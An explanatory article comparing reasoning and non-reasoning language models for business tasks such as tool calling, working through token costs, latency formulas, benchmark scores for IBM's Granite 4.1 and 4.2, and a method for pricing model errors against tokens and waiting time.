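# Reasoning and non-reasoning models in enterprise use: cost, speed and accuracy

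## How reasoning and non-reasoning models differ, and why one costs more and takes longer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Companies use these models to answer customers, sort documents, extract data and operate other software. Since 2024 there have been two kinds: reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, and non-reasoning models, which answer directly. Many models can work either way and have a setting that turns reasoning on or off. Some makers call the two modes "thinking" and "non-thinking".

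The intermediate steps that reasoning models generate raise accuracy on many benchmarks, especially in mathematics, programming and long tasks. They also add cost and delay, and users disagree about when that is worthwhile for routine work. Some think a company should use non-reasoning models wherever the two kinds score about the same. Others think it should pay for the extra accuracy because mistakes cost far more than tokens. A third group would choose between the two kinds for each request.

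### One request, two kinds of output

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to take back a water bottle. The scenario is a simplified version of one that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote to test customer-service software. The shop has connected a language model to its order system. The model cannot change the database itself, but it can write a tool call, a structured request to run a function, and the shop's software then runs that function. Once the customer has confirmed the return, a non-reasoning model writes a single line, something like this:

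`return_items(order="W1001", items=["water bottle"], refund_to="credit card")`

A reasoning model writes the same line, but only after a passage such as this one (invented for illustration):

> The customer wants to return the water bottle from order W1001. The order status is "delivered", so the return policy applies. The customer has confirmed. The function needs an order, an item and a payment method, and all three are in the conversation.

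IBM's *Granite 4.2*, the documentation for a family of models with a reasoning switch, shows example responses with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model responds to a question about the weather in Boston by writing three sentences to identify the weather function and the city it needs, then calls the function. With reasoning off, it responds to a question about the capital of France with an empty pair of reasoning markers and one short sentence.

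The order system receives the same call whether or not the model reasons first. The written reasoning gives the model a chance to catch an order that isn't eligible for a return, but if the direct call would have been right anyway, the shop has paid for text it didn't need.

### Tokens and the bill

Models read and write text as tokens. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 300 A4 pages. Providers usually quote prices per million tokens, with one price for input and a higher one for output. OpenAI's price table also lists a price for cached input, which is text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse more cheaply.

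Input and output tokens have different prices partly because the hardware processes them differently. All the input is available when the request arrives, so the hardware can process many input tokens in parallel. Output tokens have to be generated one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The model generates reasoning tokens the same way as answer tokens, so they take time. They can also help, because each extra token adds another round of computation and the answer can build on intermediate results already in the text.

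In the water-bottle case, the input is much longer than the customer's message. It contains the return policy, the order record, the conversation so far and the definition of every function the model may call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges for those definitions like any other input. The output is the function call, and a reasoning model's output also includes its reasoning.

Customers pay for the reasoning even when they cannot read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, includes a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 (86%) are hidden reasoning. A similar record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, of which 312 (90%) are reasoning. Both are samples from documentation and may not resemble a given company's traffic. OpenAI says the number of reasoning tokens can range from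 a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

Anthropic and Google can return a summary of a model's reasoning, but they charge for the full reasoning text. Developers can also leave out the summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the answer then starts arriving sooner, but the cost stays the same.

Providers report reasoning tokens differently. OpenAI and Anthropic include them in their output token counts. Google reports reasoning and output tokens separately and charges for both, so a company that looks only at the output count will underestimate what a Gemini model costs.

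Reasoning can also add two less obvious charges. The first comes from follow-up requests. After the shop's software carries out the return, it sends the result back to the model, which then writes a confirmation to the customer. That request includes the earlier conversation as input, and Anthropic bills any earlier reasoning that remains in it at the input price. The request may need little new reasoning, as Anthropic notes that its models can skip reasoning when they only have a tool's result to process. The second charge arises when a developer caps the length of the output. Reasoning counts toward the cap, so a model can reach the limit before writing any of the answer, and the shop pays for an empty response. OpenAI advises developers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

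### Cost and latency of a single request

The cost of one request follows from the token counts and the two prices:

*cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price*

Latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, is roughly

*latency ≈ time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ tokens per second*

The round numbers here are only illustrative. The input is 2,000 tokens, the tool call is 50 tokens, and the reasoning, if there is any, is 450 tokens. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million. The first token arrives after half a second, and the model then produces 100 tokens per second.

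With reasoning off, the input costs $0.0040 and the output $0.0005, for a total of $0.0045. The call takes 0.5 + 50 ÷ 100 = 1.0 second. With reasoning on, the input still costs $0.0040, but the output costs $0.0050, for a total of $0.0090. The call takes 0.5 + 500 ÷ 100 = 5.5 seconds. Reasoning increases the output tenfold, but it only doubles the cost and makes the call take 5.5 times as long.

Cost rises less than output because both versions include the same charge for the long input. If a shorter prompt or caching cut that charge to a tenth, the totals would be $0.0009 and $0.0054, a sixfold difference. A company with long prompts will therefore see a smaller percentage increase from reasoning than a company with short ones, though the increase in dollars is the same. Latency rises almost in proportion to output, since in this simple model nearly all the waiting comes from output. At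 the same prices and speed, a hard problem with 10,000 reasoning tokens would cost about ten cents and take more than a minute and a half.

The second formula uses speed measured after the first piece of the response has arrived. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defines speed this way, in tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* instead divides by the full duration of the request, which includes the initial wait, so using that figure in the formula would count the wait twice.

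The time to first token can also mislead. If a provider returns the reasoning, the first token is a reasoning token and arrives early. If the provider hides the reasoning, the customer's software may receive its first token only after the reasoning has ended, and then the second term should include only the answer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* therefore has a separate measure, the time to first answer token, which includes the time a model spends on reasoning. In the example, it is 0.5 seconds with reasoning off and 5.0 seconds with reasoning on. Customers notice this delay in a chat because they can start reading before the reply is complete. It matters less for a tool call, because software needs the complete call before running it.

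### Size is a separate choice

Whether a model reasons is a separate choice from how large it is, though people often talk as if "reasoning model" meant a big, expensive model and "non-reasoning model" a small, cheap one. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. More parameters generally mean more computation for each token, which raises the price per token and often lowers the speed. In the formulas, size affects the prices and the tokens per second, while reasoning affects the token count.

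Both large and small models can be reasoning or non-reasoning. IBM's Granite 4.2 models have 3, 8 or 30 billion parameters, and even the smallest, which IBM designed for devices with limited resources, can reason. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was an expensive model that answered directly, while the company's smaller o1-mini and o3-mini, sold at the same time, were reasoning models. Artificial Analysis labels each model as reasoning or non-reasoning and separately sorts open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) into four size classes.

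Suppose, again only for illustration, that a small model costs a tenth as much per token as the large one in the example, generates tokens twice as fast, and has the same half-second wait at the start. The figures for the water-bottle request would then be as follows.

| Model | Reasoning | Output tokens | Cost per request | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Off | 50 | $0.0045 | 1.0 s |
| Large | On | 500 | $0.0090 | 5.5 s |
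| Small | Off | 50 | $0.00045 | 0.75 s |
| Small | On | 500 | $0.0009 | 3.0 s |

The small model with reasoning on costs a fifth as much as the large model with reasoning off, but takes three times as long. Even before considering which model gets more returns right, a company might choose the small one to save money or the large one to save time.

Using a smaller model can offset some of the added cost of reasoning. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from early 2025, reports that Artificial Analysis paid $141 to test o1-mini, a small reasoning model, not much more than the $109 it paid to test GPT-4o, a larger model that answered directly. Overall, though, reasoning models cost much more to test. The bill was about $5,200 for 12 reasoning models, or more than $400 each, compared with about $2,400 for over 80 non-reasoning models, or about $30 each.

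### From o1 to models with a switch

OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that customers had to pay for reasoning they could not see. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, which the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists under January 2025. At this stage companies chose between separate models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from that period, describes the reasoning models as "planners" and the GPT models as "workhorses", and recommends combining them. By early 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), every leading laboratory had a reasoning model and still offered non-reasoning or hybrid ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then let developers turn reasoning on or off within a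 single model. In the preview version, output cost $0.60 per million tokens with reasoning off and $3.50 with it on, according to a thread on Google's developer forum, *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?*. The official release had a single price of $2.50, as forum user mtc pointed out in *Pricing for Gemini 2.5 API*. Some of the newest models do not let developers turn reasoning off completely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answers directly unless the developer turns reasoning on, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject any request to turn it off, although they can still skip it on simple questions.

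### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the public evidence about routine work comes from four benchmarks. IFEval and IFBench test instruction following, or whether a model meets explicit requirements for an answer, such as its format, length or content. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and τ-bench (tau-bench) test tool calls.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a short program can check. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of instruction, such as including a keyword, writing in capitals or avoiding commas. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a wrong answer within the limit passes.

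IFEval had become too easy by 2025, when even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models were overfitted to IFEval's few types of instruction. The paper introduced a replacement, IFBench, which has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question in the text. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

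The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures whether a model writes the right function call with the right arguments. In one of its simplest items, which *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reproduces, the model must use a supplied function to find the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5. The correct output is `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)`. The scoring program parses the call into its grammatical parts, so it can check thousands of functions without running them (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). Harder items offer several functions, require several calls at once, or provide only an unsuitable function, in which case the model should make no call. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) describes these types in detail.

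The first version of BFCL tested single exchanges like the triangle example. Version 3 added conversations with several turns, and version 4 added web search and memory. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, these agentic tasks make up 40% of the overall version 4 score and conversations another 30%. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles single calls, which are what the water-bottle request needs.

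τ-bench comes closest to that request. A second language model plays the customer, and the model under test has to talk to this customer, follow a written company policy and call functions that change a database. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the full version of the water-bottle task, the customer also wants to exchange two other items from the same order, but the policy permits only one return or exchange per order. The customer prefers whichever option saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. To pass, the model has to return the bottle, make no other change to the database and mention both amounts in its replies. The scoring program compares the final database with the correct one. It would miss a model that issued the right return without first asking the customer to confirm, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

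Yao and colleagues also measure consistency using pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. They run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and average C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*) over all tasks, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. A model that succeeded nine times in ten on every task would have a pass^8 of 43%. In the original tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes how the customer in these tasks can use tools too, much as in a technical support call.

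## The case for non-reasoning models in routine work

IBM argued for non-reasoning models when it released Granite 4.1 on 29 April 2026. Granite 4.1 is a family of open-weight language models for business software, with sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and all three answer directly. In the announcement, IBM acknowledged that reasoning models had become popular but wrote that they were not always the most efficient way to get a result. It added that in companies, "token costs and speed are often as important as performance". IBM concluded that it makes sense for a company to use a non-reasoning model when it costs less than a reasoning model and has similar benchmark scores.

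IBM made this argument only for "select tasks", giving instruction following and tool calling as examples. The online shop needs both, since its model must follow the return policy and write correct calls to the order system. IBM did not extend the argument to mathematics or programming.

### Why direct answers are predictable

Rameswar Panda, the key architect of the Granite language models, listed the benefits in the same announcement as "predictable latency, stable token usage, and lower operational cost". All three depend on the number of output tokens. In the water-bottle example, the tool call is about 50 tokens long however complicated the customer's story, so the large model with reasoning off takes about one second every time. If reasoning adds 200 tokens for an easy return and 2,000 for a confusing one, the same call takes from 3 to 21 seconds and costs from $0.0065 to $0.0245.

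The variation is a problem in itself. The shop has to decide how long its software should wait before giving up on a call, how much computing capacity to reserve and how much to budget for the month. All of that is easier when every call uses about the same number of tokens. (Stable token use doesn't guarantee stable answers, though. A model can write 50 tokens every time and still pick the wrong item on some attempts.)

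Delays also add up when software makes several calls in a row, because each call has to wait for the one before it. Cox and Soule made this point for IBM in early 2025 in *Bringing reasoning to Granite*. In a test they described, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took up to 50.9 seconds to answer "Where is Rome?", while DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, gave nearly the same answer in 11.2 seconds. The exact ratio means little, because this was one question on one hosting service and 11 seconds is slow for a direct answer. But R1 did write several paragraphs about how to approach a question that required no reasoning.

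### How IBM trained Granite 4.1

IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes training on about 15 trillion tokens of text in five phases, starting mostly with web pages and moving towards mathematics, code and more carefully selected material. In the third and fourth phases, IBM added long reasoning traces, which are written-out solutions like those a reasoning model produces. These traces made up about 12.5% of the 2 trillion tokens in the third phase and 6% of the half trillion in the fourth. Together they total roughly 280 billion tokens, a little under 2% of all the training text.

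IBM then trained the models on about 4.1 million examples of good responses. To select them, it had another language model grade each response on qualities such as correctness, conciseness and instruction following. The grading process also checked tool calls against the list of permitted functions and their parameters. The last step was four stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The first stage mixed instruction following, structured output and database queries with mathematics, science and logic. The second improved general conversation but lowered the mathematics scores, so IBM added a final stage of mathematics to raise them again.

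So the Granite 4.1 models learned from a great deal of written reasoning, even though they answer without it. If that reasoning improved their answers, IBM paid for it once, during training, and customers don't pay for it with every request. How much it helped is unclear, because IBM does not compare the models with versions trained without it.

A non-reasoning model can write out its steps when a prompt asks for them, but those steps cost as much as any other output tokens. IBM tested Granite 4.1 this way on several mathematics and science benchmarks, which it labels "CoT", for chain of thought. It does not use that label for the instruction-following and tool-calling scores, and its sample tool call, a request for the weather in London, consists of the call alone. The savings IBM describes therefore apply to tasks where the model can give a short answer without writing out steps.

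### What the scores show

IBM reported results on IFEval, the older instruction-following benchmark, and on version 3 of BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard. Artificial Analysis provides independent scores on two harder tests, IFBench and τ²-bench. Design for Online lists these scores in *Granite 4.1 30B* (2026), in *Granite 4.1 3B* for the smallest model, and on a similar page for the 8B model. Opper's *Granite 4.1 8B* gives the same 8B results, rounded, and specifies that the τ²-bench tasks are the telecom ones.

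| Benchmark | Tested by | Granite 4.1 3B | Granite 4.1 8B | Granite 4.1 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | IBM | 82.3% | 87.1% | 89.7% |
| BFCL v3 | IBM | 60.8% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| IFBench | Artificial Analysis | 33.7% | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| τ²-bench telecom | Artificial Analysis | 19.6% | 27.8% | 42.1% |

IBM's argument depends on the scores being similar, but it compared Granite 4.1 only with models that were answering without reasoning. IBM wrote that Granite 4.1 performed competitively with other open models, including the latest from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, "with thinking disabled". This shows that Granite 4.1 is a reasonable choice for a company that has already decided against reasoning. It does not show that Granite 4.1 matches models that do reason, which a company would want to know before giving up reasoning to save money. IBM could have checked this by also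 testing Gemma and Qwen with reasoning on. A one-point gap between them and Granite 4.1 would have supported IBM's argument, but a ten-point gap would have weakened it badly.

Using IFEval also made similar scores more likely, because even very small models do well on it, which leaves reasoning little room to help. IFBench leaves more room, and the 30B model scored about half as high on it as on IFEval. Some of that drop may be because IFBench is harder. But its constraints are also less familiar to models, and a company's own formatting rules may well be unfamiliar too.

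Sampling error also makes it hard to compare models on IFBench. If a model's true success rate on the benchmark's 300 prompts is 78%, the standard error of its score (the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 300), or about 2.4 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √2 × 2.4, or roughly 6.6 points, if their mistakes are independent, and smaller if they tend to fail on the same prompts. Even so, two models that look tied on IFBench could differ by several points in practice, and a company that makes a million calls a month might notice the difference.

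### Granite 4.2 reasons by default

IBM released Granite 4.2 on 25 August 2026, less than four months after Granite 4.1. The new models come in the same three sizes, but they reason unless the developer turns reasoning off. According to IBM's documentation for the middle size, *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), the model gets its reasoning ability from further training of the 4.1 base model, which included examples of reasoning and tool calling, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks such as tool use and instruction following.

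In *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, IBM says that business tasks can be ambiguous and take many steps. A model has to follow complex instructions, choose the right tools, use them in the right order and check the result. IBM says reasoning helps it do this more reliably and catch mistakes before they have consequences.

This is partly compatible with the 4.1 argument, since a company could use direct answers for single calls and reasoning for long jobs. But IBM also says in its 4.2 documentation that a model makes "more accurate function calls" when it reasons first, and its example is a simple question about the weather in Boston. In April, IBM had said that companies could do without reasoning for tool calling.

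Cox and Soule had previously announced an early version of IBM's Granite 3.2 with a switch for turning reasoning on or off. They reported that reasoning greatly improved scores on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, which they described as tests of complex instruction following. Those benchmarks use a language model to judge which of two responses is better, so they provide little evidence of whether a response keeps to a word limit.

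Developers can turn reasoning off or choose a low-effort mode for brief reasoning. IBM suggests a limit of 2,048 output tokens with reasoning off and 8,192 with it on, or more for complex problems. By default, the software removes earlier reasoning from a conversation, so customers don't pay for it again as input.

IBM's *Granite*, the current product page, lists these scores:

| Benchmark | Granite 4.2 3B | Granite 4.2 8B | Granite 4.2 30B |
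|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 74.3% | 79.3% | 77.2% |
| BFCL v4 | 52.4% | 50.3% | 61.4% |

The larger models do not always score higher. The 8B model scores about two points above the 30B on IFBench, although that gap is well within the margin of error. It also scores slightly below the 3B on BFCL v4. IBM's own figures differ in places. The 8B model's documentation lists 52.4% on BFCL v4, about level with the 3B. The difference is larger on τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-bench, where the product page lists 68.1% for the 8B model and the documentation lists an average of 58.1%.

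Comparing these scores with the ones IBM published for Granite 4.1 would be misleading because IBM has changed benchmarks. IBM listed IFEval and BFCL v3 on its earlier product page and now uses IFBench and BFCL v4. The 30B model's tool-calling score fell from 73.7% to 61.4% between the two generations, but BFCL v4 added agentic tasks, so the drop does not show that reasoning made the model worse at calling tools.

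IFBench allows a closer comparison, because Artificial Analysis ran it on Granite 4.1. IBM's scores for Granite 4.2 are higher than those results by about 41 points for the 3B and 8B models and 33 points for the 30B. Differences in testing probably account for little of the gap, although Artificial Analysis runs 294 of the 300 prompts, according to LabIndex, a reference site on AI benchmarks. More importantly, IBM changed the training as well as adding reasoning, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The IFBench research found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked constraints substantially improves a model's ability to obey them. Granite 4.2 had reinforcement learning on instruction following, so it might score well even with reasoning off.

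Running Granite 4.2 on IFBench in both modes would help separate the two effects. The product page and the 8B model's documentation give only one score per model on each benchmark, presumably with reasoning on, since that is the default. Opper's *Granite 4.2 30B* lists independent results for the largest model but omits IFBench, which may be because, according to LabIndex, the benchmark is no longer part of Artificial Analysis' overall index. The independent listings do show the 30B model improving on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, from 48% for Granite 4.1 to 64% for Granite 4.2, but those questions are very different from routine work such as processing a return.

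### What a company saves with Granite

The two generations also make it possible to put real prices on IBM's argument. Design for Online lists Granite 4.1 8B at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B* gives prices of $0.06 and $0.25 for its successor. With the token counts from the water-bottle example (2,000 of input, 50 for the call and 450 for any reasoning), a million requests would cost:

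| Model | Reasoning | Cost of a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 8B | None | $105 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Off | $133 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | On | $245 |

A reasoned answer from the newer model costs more than twice as much as a direct answer from the older one, but the difference is only $140 per million requests. At these prices, cost is a weak reason to choose a non-reasoning model unless the reasoning is much longer or the number of requests is enormous. It is a stronger reason with large models, whose tokens can cost many times more.

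Latency is a stronger argument against reasoning here. Artificial Analysis found that Granite 4.2 8B took 36 seconds to begin its answer, compared with a median of 7.2 seconds for open-weight models of similar size. If each of five successive calls took 36 seconds, the customer would wait three minutes. A simple return might need less reasoning than the test prompts did, but even a fraction of that delay would be noticeable in a chat.

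IBM now bases its cost argument on model size. It describes Granite 4.2 as competitive with larger reasoning models "at a fraction of the cost", and one of its charts compares the 30B model with the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Independent figures also suggest that reasoning can be inexpensive with a cheap model. In Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning on has the second-lowest cost per task of all the models tested, at less than a cent.

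### Other makers

OpenAI had promoted a non-reasoning model for similar work a year before IBM. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, announced major gains over GPT-4o in coding and instruction following. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only to developers, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* described it as designed for practical use in companies. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-4.1*, calls it the company's "smartest non-reasoning model" and recommends it for instruction following and tool calling, the two tasks IBM later chose. It cites low latency as the advantage of leaving out the reasoning step. For complex tasks, however, the same page now recommends starting with GPT-5, which can reason.

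The French company Mistral AI also sees a use for direct answers, but no longer sells a separate model for them in this range. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* introduces a 2026 model that replaces three specialised ones: Magistral for reasoning, Devstral for coding and Mistral Small for ordinary instructions. Developers can switch it between fast responses and longer reasoning instead of changing models for each task. Mistral Medium 3.5 also lets developers set the reasoning effort for each request, and can handle both a quick chat reply and a complex job with many steps, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*.

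IBM followed the same pattern when it moved from Granite 4.1 to 4.2, making direct answers a setting. Companies can still download Granite 4.1, though Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.1 8B* marks the 8B model as deprecated and suggests considering its successor. A company that wants only direct answers can choose between Granite 4.1 and Granite 4.2 with reasoning off. Granite 4.2 costs slightly more per token at the listed prices, and IBM's published scores don't show whether, with reasoning off, it follows instructions or calls tools better than 4.1.

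## The case for paying for accuracy: errors, tokens and time in dollars

IBM argues for Granite 4.1 by comparing benchmark scores, token costs and speed, but doesn't include the cost of a wrong answer. If the shop's model refunds the wrong item, an employee has to find and correct the mistake. Ten minutes of that employee's time at $20 an hour costs $3.33, the same as 370 tool calls with reasoning from the large model in the water-bottle example.

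In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Caltech researchers Zellinger and Thomson (2025) turned this comparison into a method for choosing models. They recommend that companies automating meaningful human work typically use the most powerful model available, because its mistakes are likely to cost far more than its tokens. They also found that sending every request to such a model often beat trying a cheaper one first.

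### Putting a price on mistakes

Companies often compare models on a chart of cost against accuracy, which helps when one model is both cheaper and more accurate than another. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) reports average results for four models on 500 hard mathematics questions. DeepSeek R1 cost $0.079 per question and got 5.8% wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, also a reasoning model, cost $0.0095 and got 2.8% wrong, so on cost and accuracy alone there is no reason to choose R1.

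The chart doesn't help in choosing between Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model from Meta that cost only $0.0036 per question but got 30.6% wrong. On a thousand questions, Qwen3 would cost $5.90 more and make 278 fewer mistakes, so it is worth the extra money if each mistake costs more than about two cents.

Zellinger and Thomson therefore ask for two prices. The price of error is what an organisation would pay to avoid one wrong output, and the price of latency is what it would pay to get an answer one second sooner. Each request then earns a reward:

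*reward = −(dollar cost + price of latency × seconds + price of error if the answer is wrong)*

The reward is always negative, so the best model is the one whose average is closest to zero. Over many requests, the last term averages out to the price of error times the error rate. (A further term covers systems that may decline to answer.)

As an example, the researchers pose the problem of a company that loses $50 on every error and values a minute at $1. The measurements in *Fail Fast, or Ask* are enough to work out an answer for four models:

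| Model | Error rate | Latency | Token cost | Total cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.8% | 67.6 s | $0.019 | $3.05 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | 125.9 s | $0.0095 | $3.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | 89.7 s | $0.079 | $4.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.6% | 12.4 s | $0.0036 | $15.51 |

OpenAI's o3 costs this company less overall than Qwen3, even though Qwen3 is more accurate and its tokens cost less. Qwen3 takes 58 seconds longer, which costs the company 97 cents, and its lower error rate saves only 50 cents. Tokens make up two cents of o3's $3.05 total.

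### The break-even rule

The formula also gives a rule for deciding when reasoning is worthwhile. Reasoning is the better choice when its expected total is lower:

*cost with reasoning + price of latency × seconds with reasoning + price of error × error rate with reasoning < the same sum without reasoning*

Collecting the error terms on one side and dividing by the difference in error rates gives

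*price of error > (extra dollar cost + price of latency × extra seconds) ÷ fall in error rate*

For the water-bottle request, reasoning with the large model adds $0.0045 and 4.5 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that it cuts the share of wrong calls from 5% to 3%, a fall of 0.02. If the wait costs nothing, reasoning saves money when a mistake costs more than $0.0045 ÷ 0.02, or about 23 cents. If the shop values the customer's time at $12 an hour, the wait adds 1.5 cents, and the break-even cost of a mistake rises to $0.0195 ÷ 0.02, or about 98 cents. Correcting a wrong refund costs $3.33, which is above both thresholds, so the shop should turn reasoning on.

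If reasoning cuts wrong calls only from 5% to 4.8%, the break-even price is $9.75, and the shop would do better to accept the extra mistakes.

### The experiment on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson tested their method on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. They drew 500 questions with numeric answers from each of levels 1, 3 and 5. They compared three reasoning models (o3, R1 and Qwen3 235B) with three non-reasoning ones (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B), and told all six to work step by step. Llama 3.1 405B then marked the answers against the reference solutions.

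The reasoning models got between 2.8% and 5.8% of the hardest questions wrong, compared with 22.0% to 30.6% for the non-reasoning models. According to the researchers, reasoning costs 10 to 100 times as much per question and takes up to 10 times as long. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.1 may be the most telling, because OpenAI sold them at identical prices per token. GPT-4.1 got 22.0% of the hardest questions wrong, while o3 got 3.8% wrong.

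When latency was assigned no cost, the average reasoning model beat the average non-reasoning model once a mistake cost more than $0.14 on the hardest questions, or $0.20 on those of medium difficulty. Zellinger and Thomson illustrate how low these thresholds are with a worker who needs five minutes to redo a task that the model got wrong. At any wage above $2.40 an hour, that mistake costs more than $0.20.

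The thresholds are much higher when waiting has a price. Reasoning models were generally the best choice when an error cost more than $10, as long as a minute of waiting cost no more than $5. When a minute cost $10, equivalent to a wage of $600 an hour, the threshold rose to $100 per error. These figures are rough because the researchers tested error prices only in steps of ten.

The paper is inconsistent about its own thresholds. Its abstract gives $0.01 with latency free, while its results section gives $0.20. The latest version, a chapter of Zellinger (2026), in *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, has the same problem: the introduction gives $0.01, and $10 when a minute costs $10, but the results give $0.14 to $0.20 and $100. The figures from the results are the ones to use, because they fit the measurements better. Applying the break-even rule to each reasoning model in *Fail Fast, or Ask*,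 with Llama 3.1 405B as the alternative, gives these prices of error:

| Reasoning model | Extra cost | Extra time | Fall in error rate | Break-even, latency free | At $1 a minute | At $10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | $0.0059 | 113.5 s | 27.8 points | $0.02 | $6.83 | $68 |
| o3 | $0.0154 | 55.2 s | 26.8 points | $0.06 | $3.49 | $34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.0754 | 77.3 s | 24.8 points | $0.30 | $5.50 | $52 |

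If latency is free, averaging the three reasoning models first gives a break-even price of about $0.12, close to the $0.14 in the results. If latency costs $10 a minute, every model's break-even price is well above $10. If anything, the table overstates the case for reasoning, because it compares the reasoning models with Llama 3.1 405B, the least accurate of the three non-reasoning models.

The table also shows that tokens are a small part of the extra expense when somebody is waiting. Even at $1 a minute, time accounts for at least 94% of it for all three models. The argument that mistakes cost more than tokens is therefore strongest for work that can run in the background, such as sorting documents overnight. But large background jobs can still take too long. Zellinger and Thomson calculate that processing a million database records at 30 seconds each would take about a year, although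 a company could shorten that by running many requests at once.

### Estimating the price of an error

Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a bad result from an online shop's search engine costs perhaps $1, and a mistake in medical notes more than $100. The shop also loses customers with every extra tenth of a second of delay, so it might want a fast model despite the errors. The researchers left such applications out of their experiment, which covered only tasks that a person might otherwise do.

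They work through one estimate in detail, for a mistaken medical diagnosis. They count only the cost of malpractice lawsuits, so they need the average cost of a lawsuit and the chance that an error leads to one. They get that chance from Bayes' theorem:

*P(lawsuit given error) = P(error given lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) ÷ P(error)*

The inputs come from studies of American medicine:

- The average payout is $485,348, which they round to $500,000.
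- About two thirds of malpractice suits follow a genuine medical error.
- A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim in any year, or one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, the doctor makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses in that time, so the chance of a lawsuit is 1 in 100,000 per diagnosis.
- One adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. Because people may receive several diagnoses a year, the researchers assume an error in 1 diagnosis out of 100.

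The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then ⅔ × (1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 100), or 1 in 1,500. Multiplying that by $500,000 gives about $333 per error.

The $333 figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and the researchers themselves introduce it as "about $1,000". If only one diagnosis in 1,000 were wrong, the same calculation would give $3,333. Some claims never end in a payout, which would lower the figure, but a hospital might pay a good deal to spare a patient harm even when nobody sues. The exact figure hardly matters if nobody is waiting for the answer, because the three reasoning models cost about 3 cents more per question than Llama 3.1 405B on average. At $333 per error, they would recover that cost by preventing one error in 11,000 diagnoses.

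In most businesses, a mistake costs mainly staff time, which does not appear on the token bill. tianpan.co's *Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026), an engineer's blog post, points out that the requests a cheap model gets wrong come back as support tickets and employee reviews of the output. At a million requests a day and a 5% failure rate, there would be 50,000 such cases a day. At the water-bottle prices, reasoning on every request would add $4,500 a day. If each failure costs $3.33 to correct, reasoning would have to prevent only 1,350 of the 50,000 to cover its token costs.

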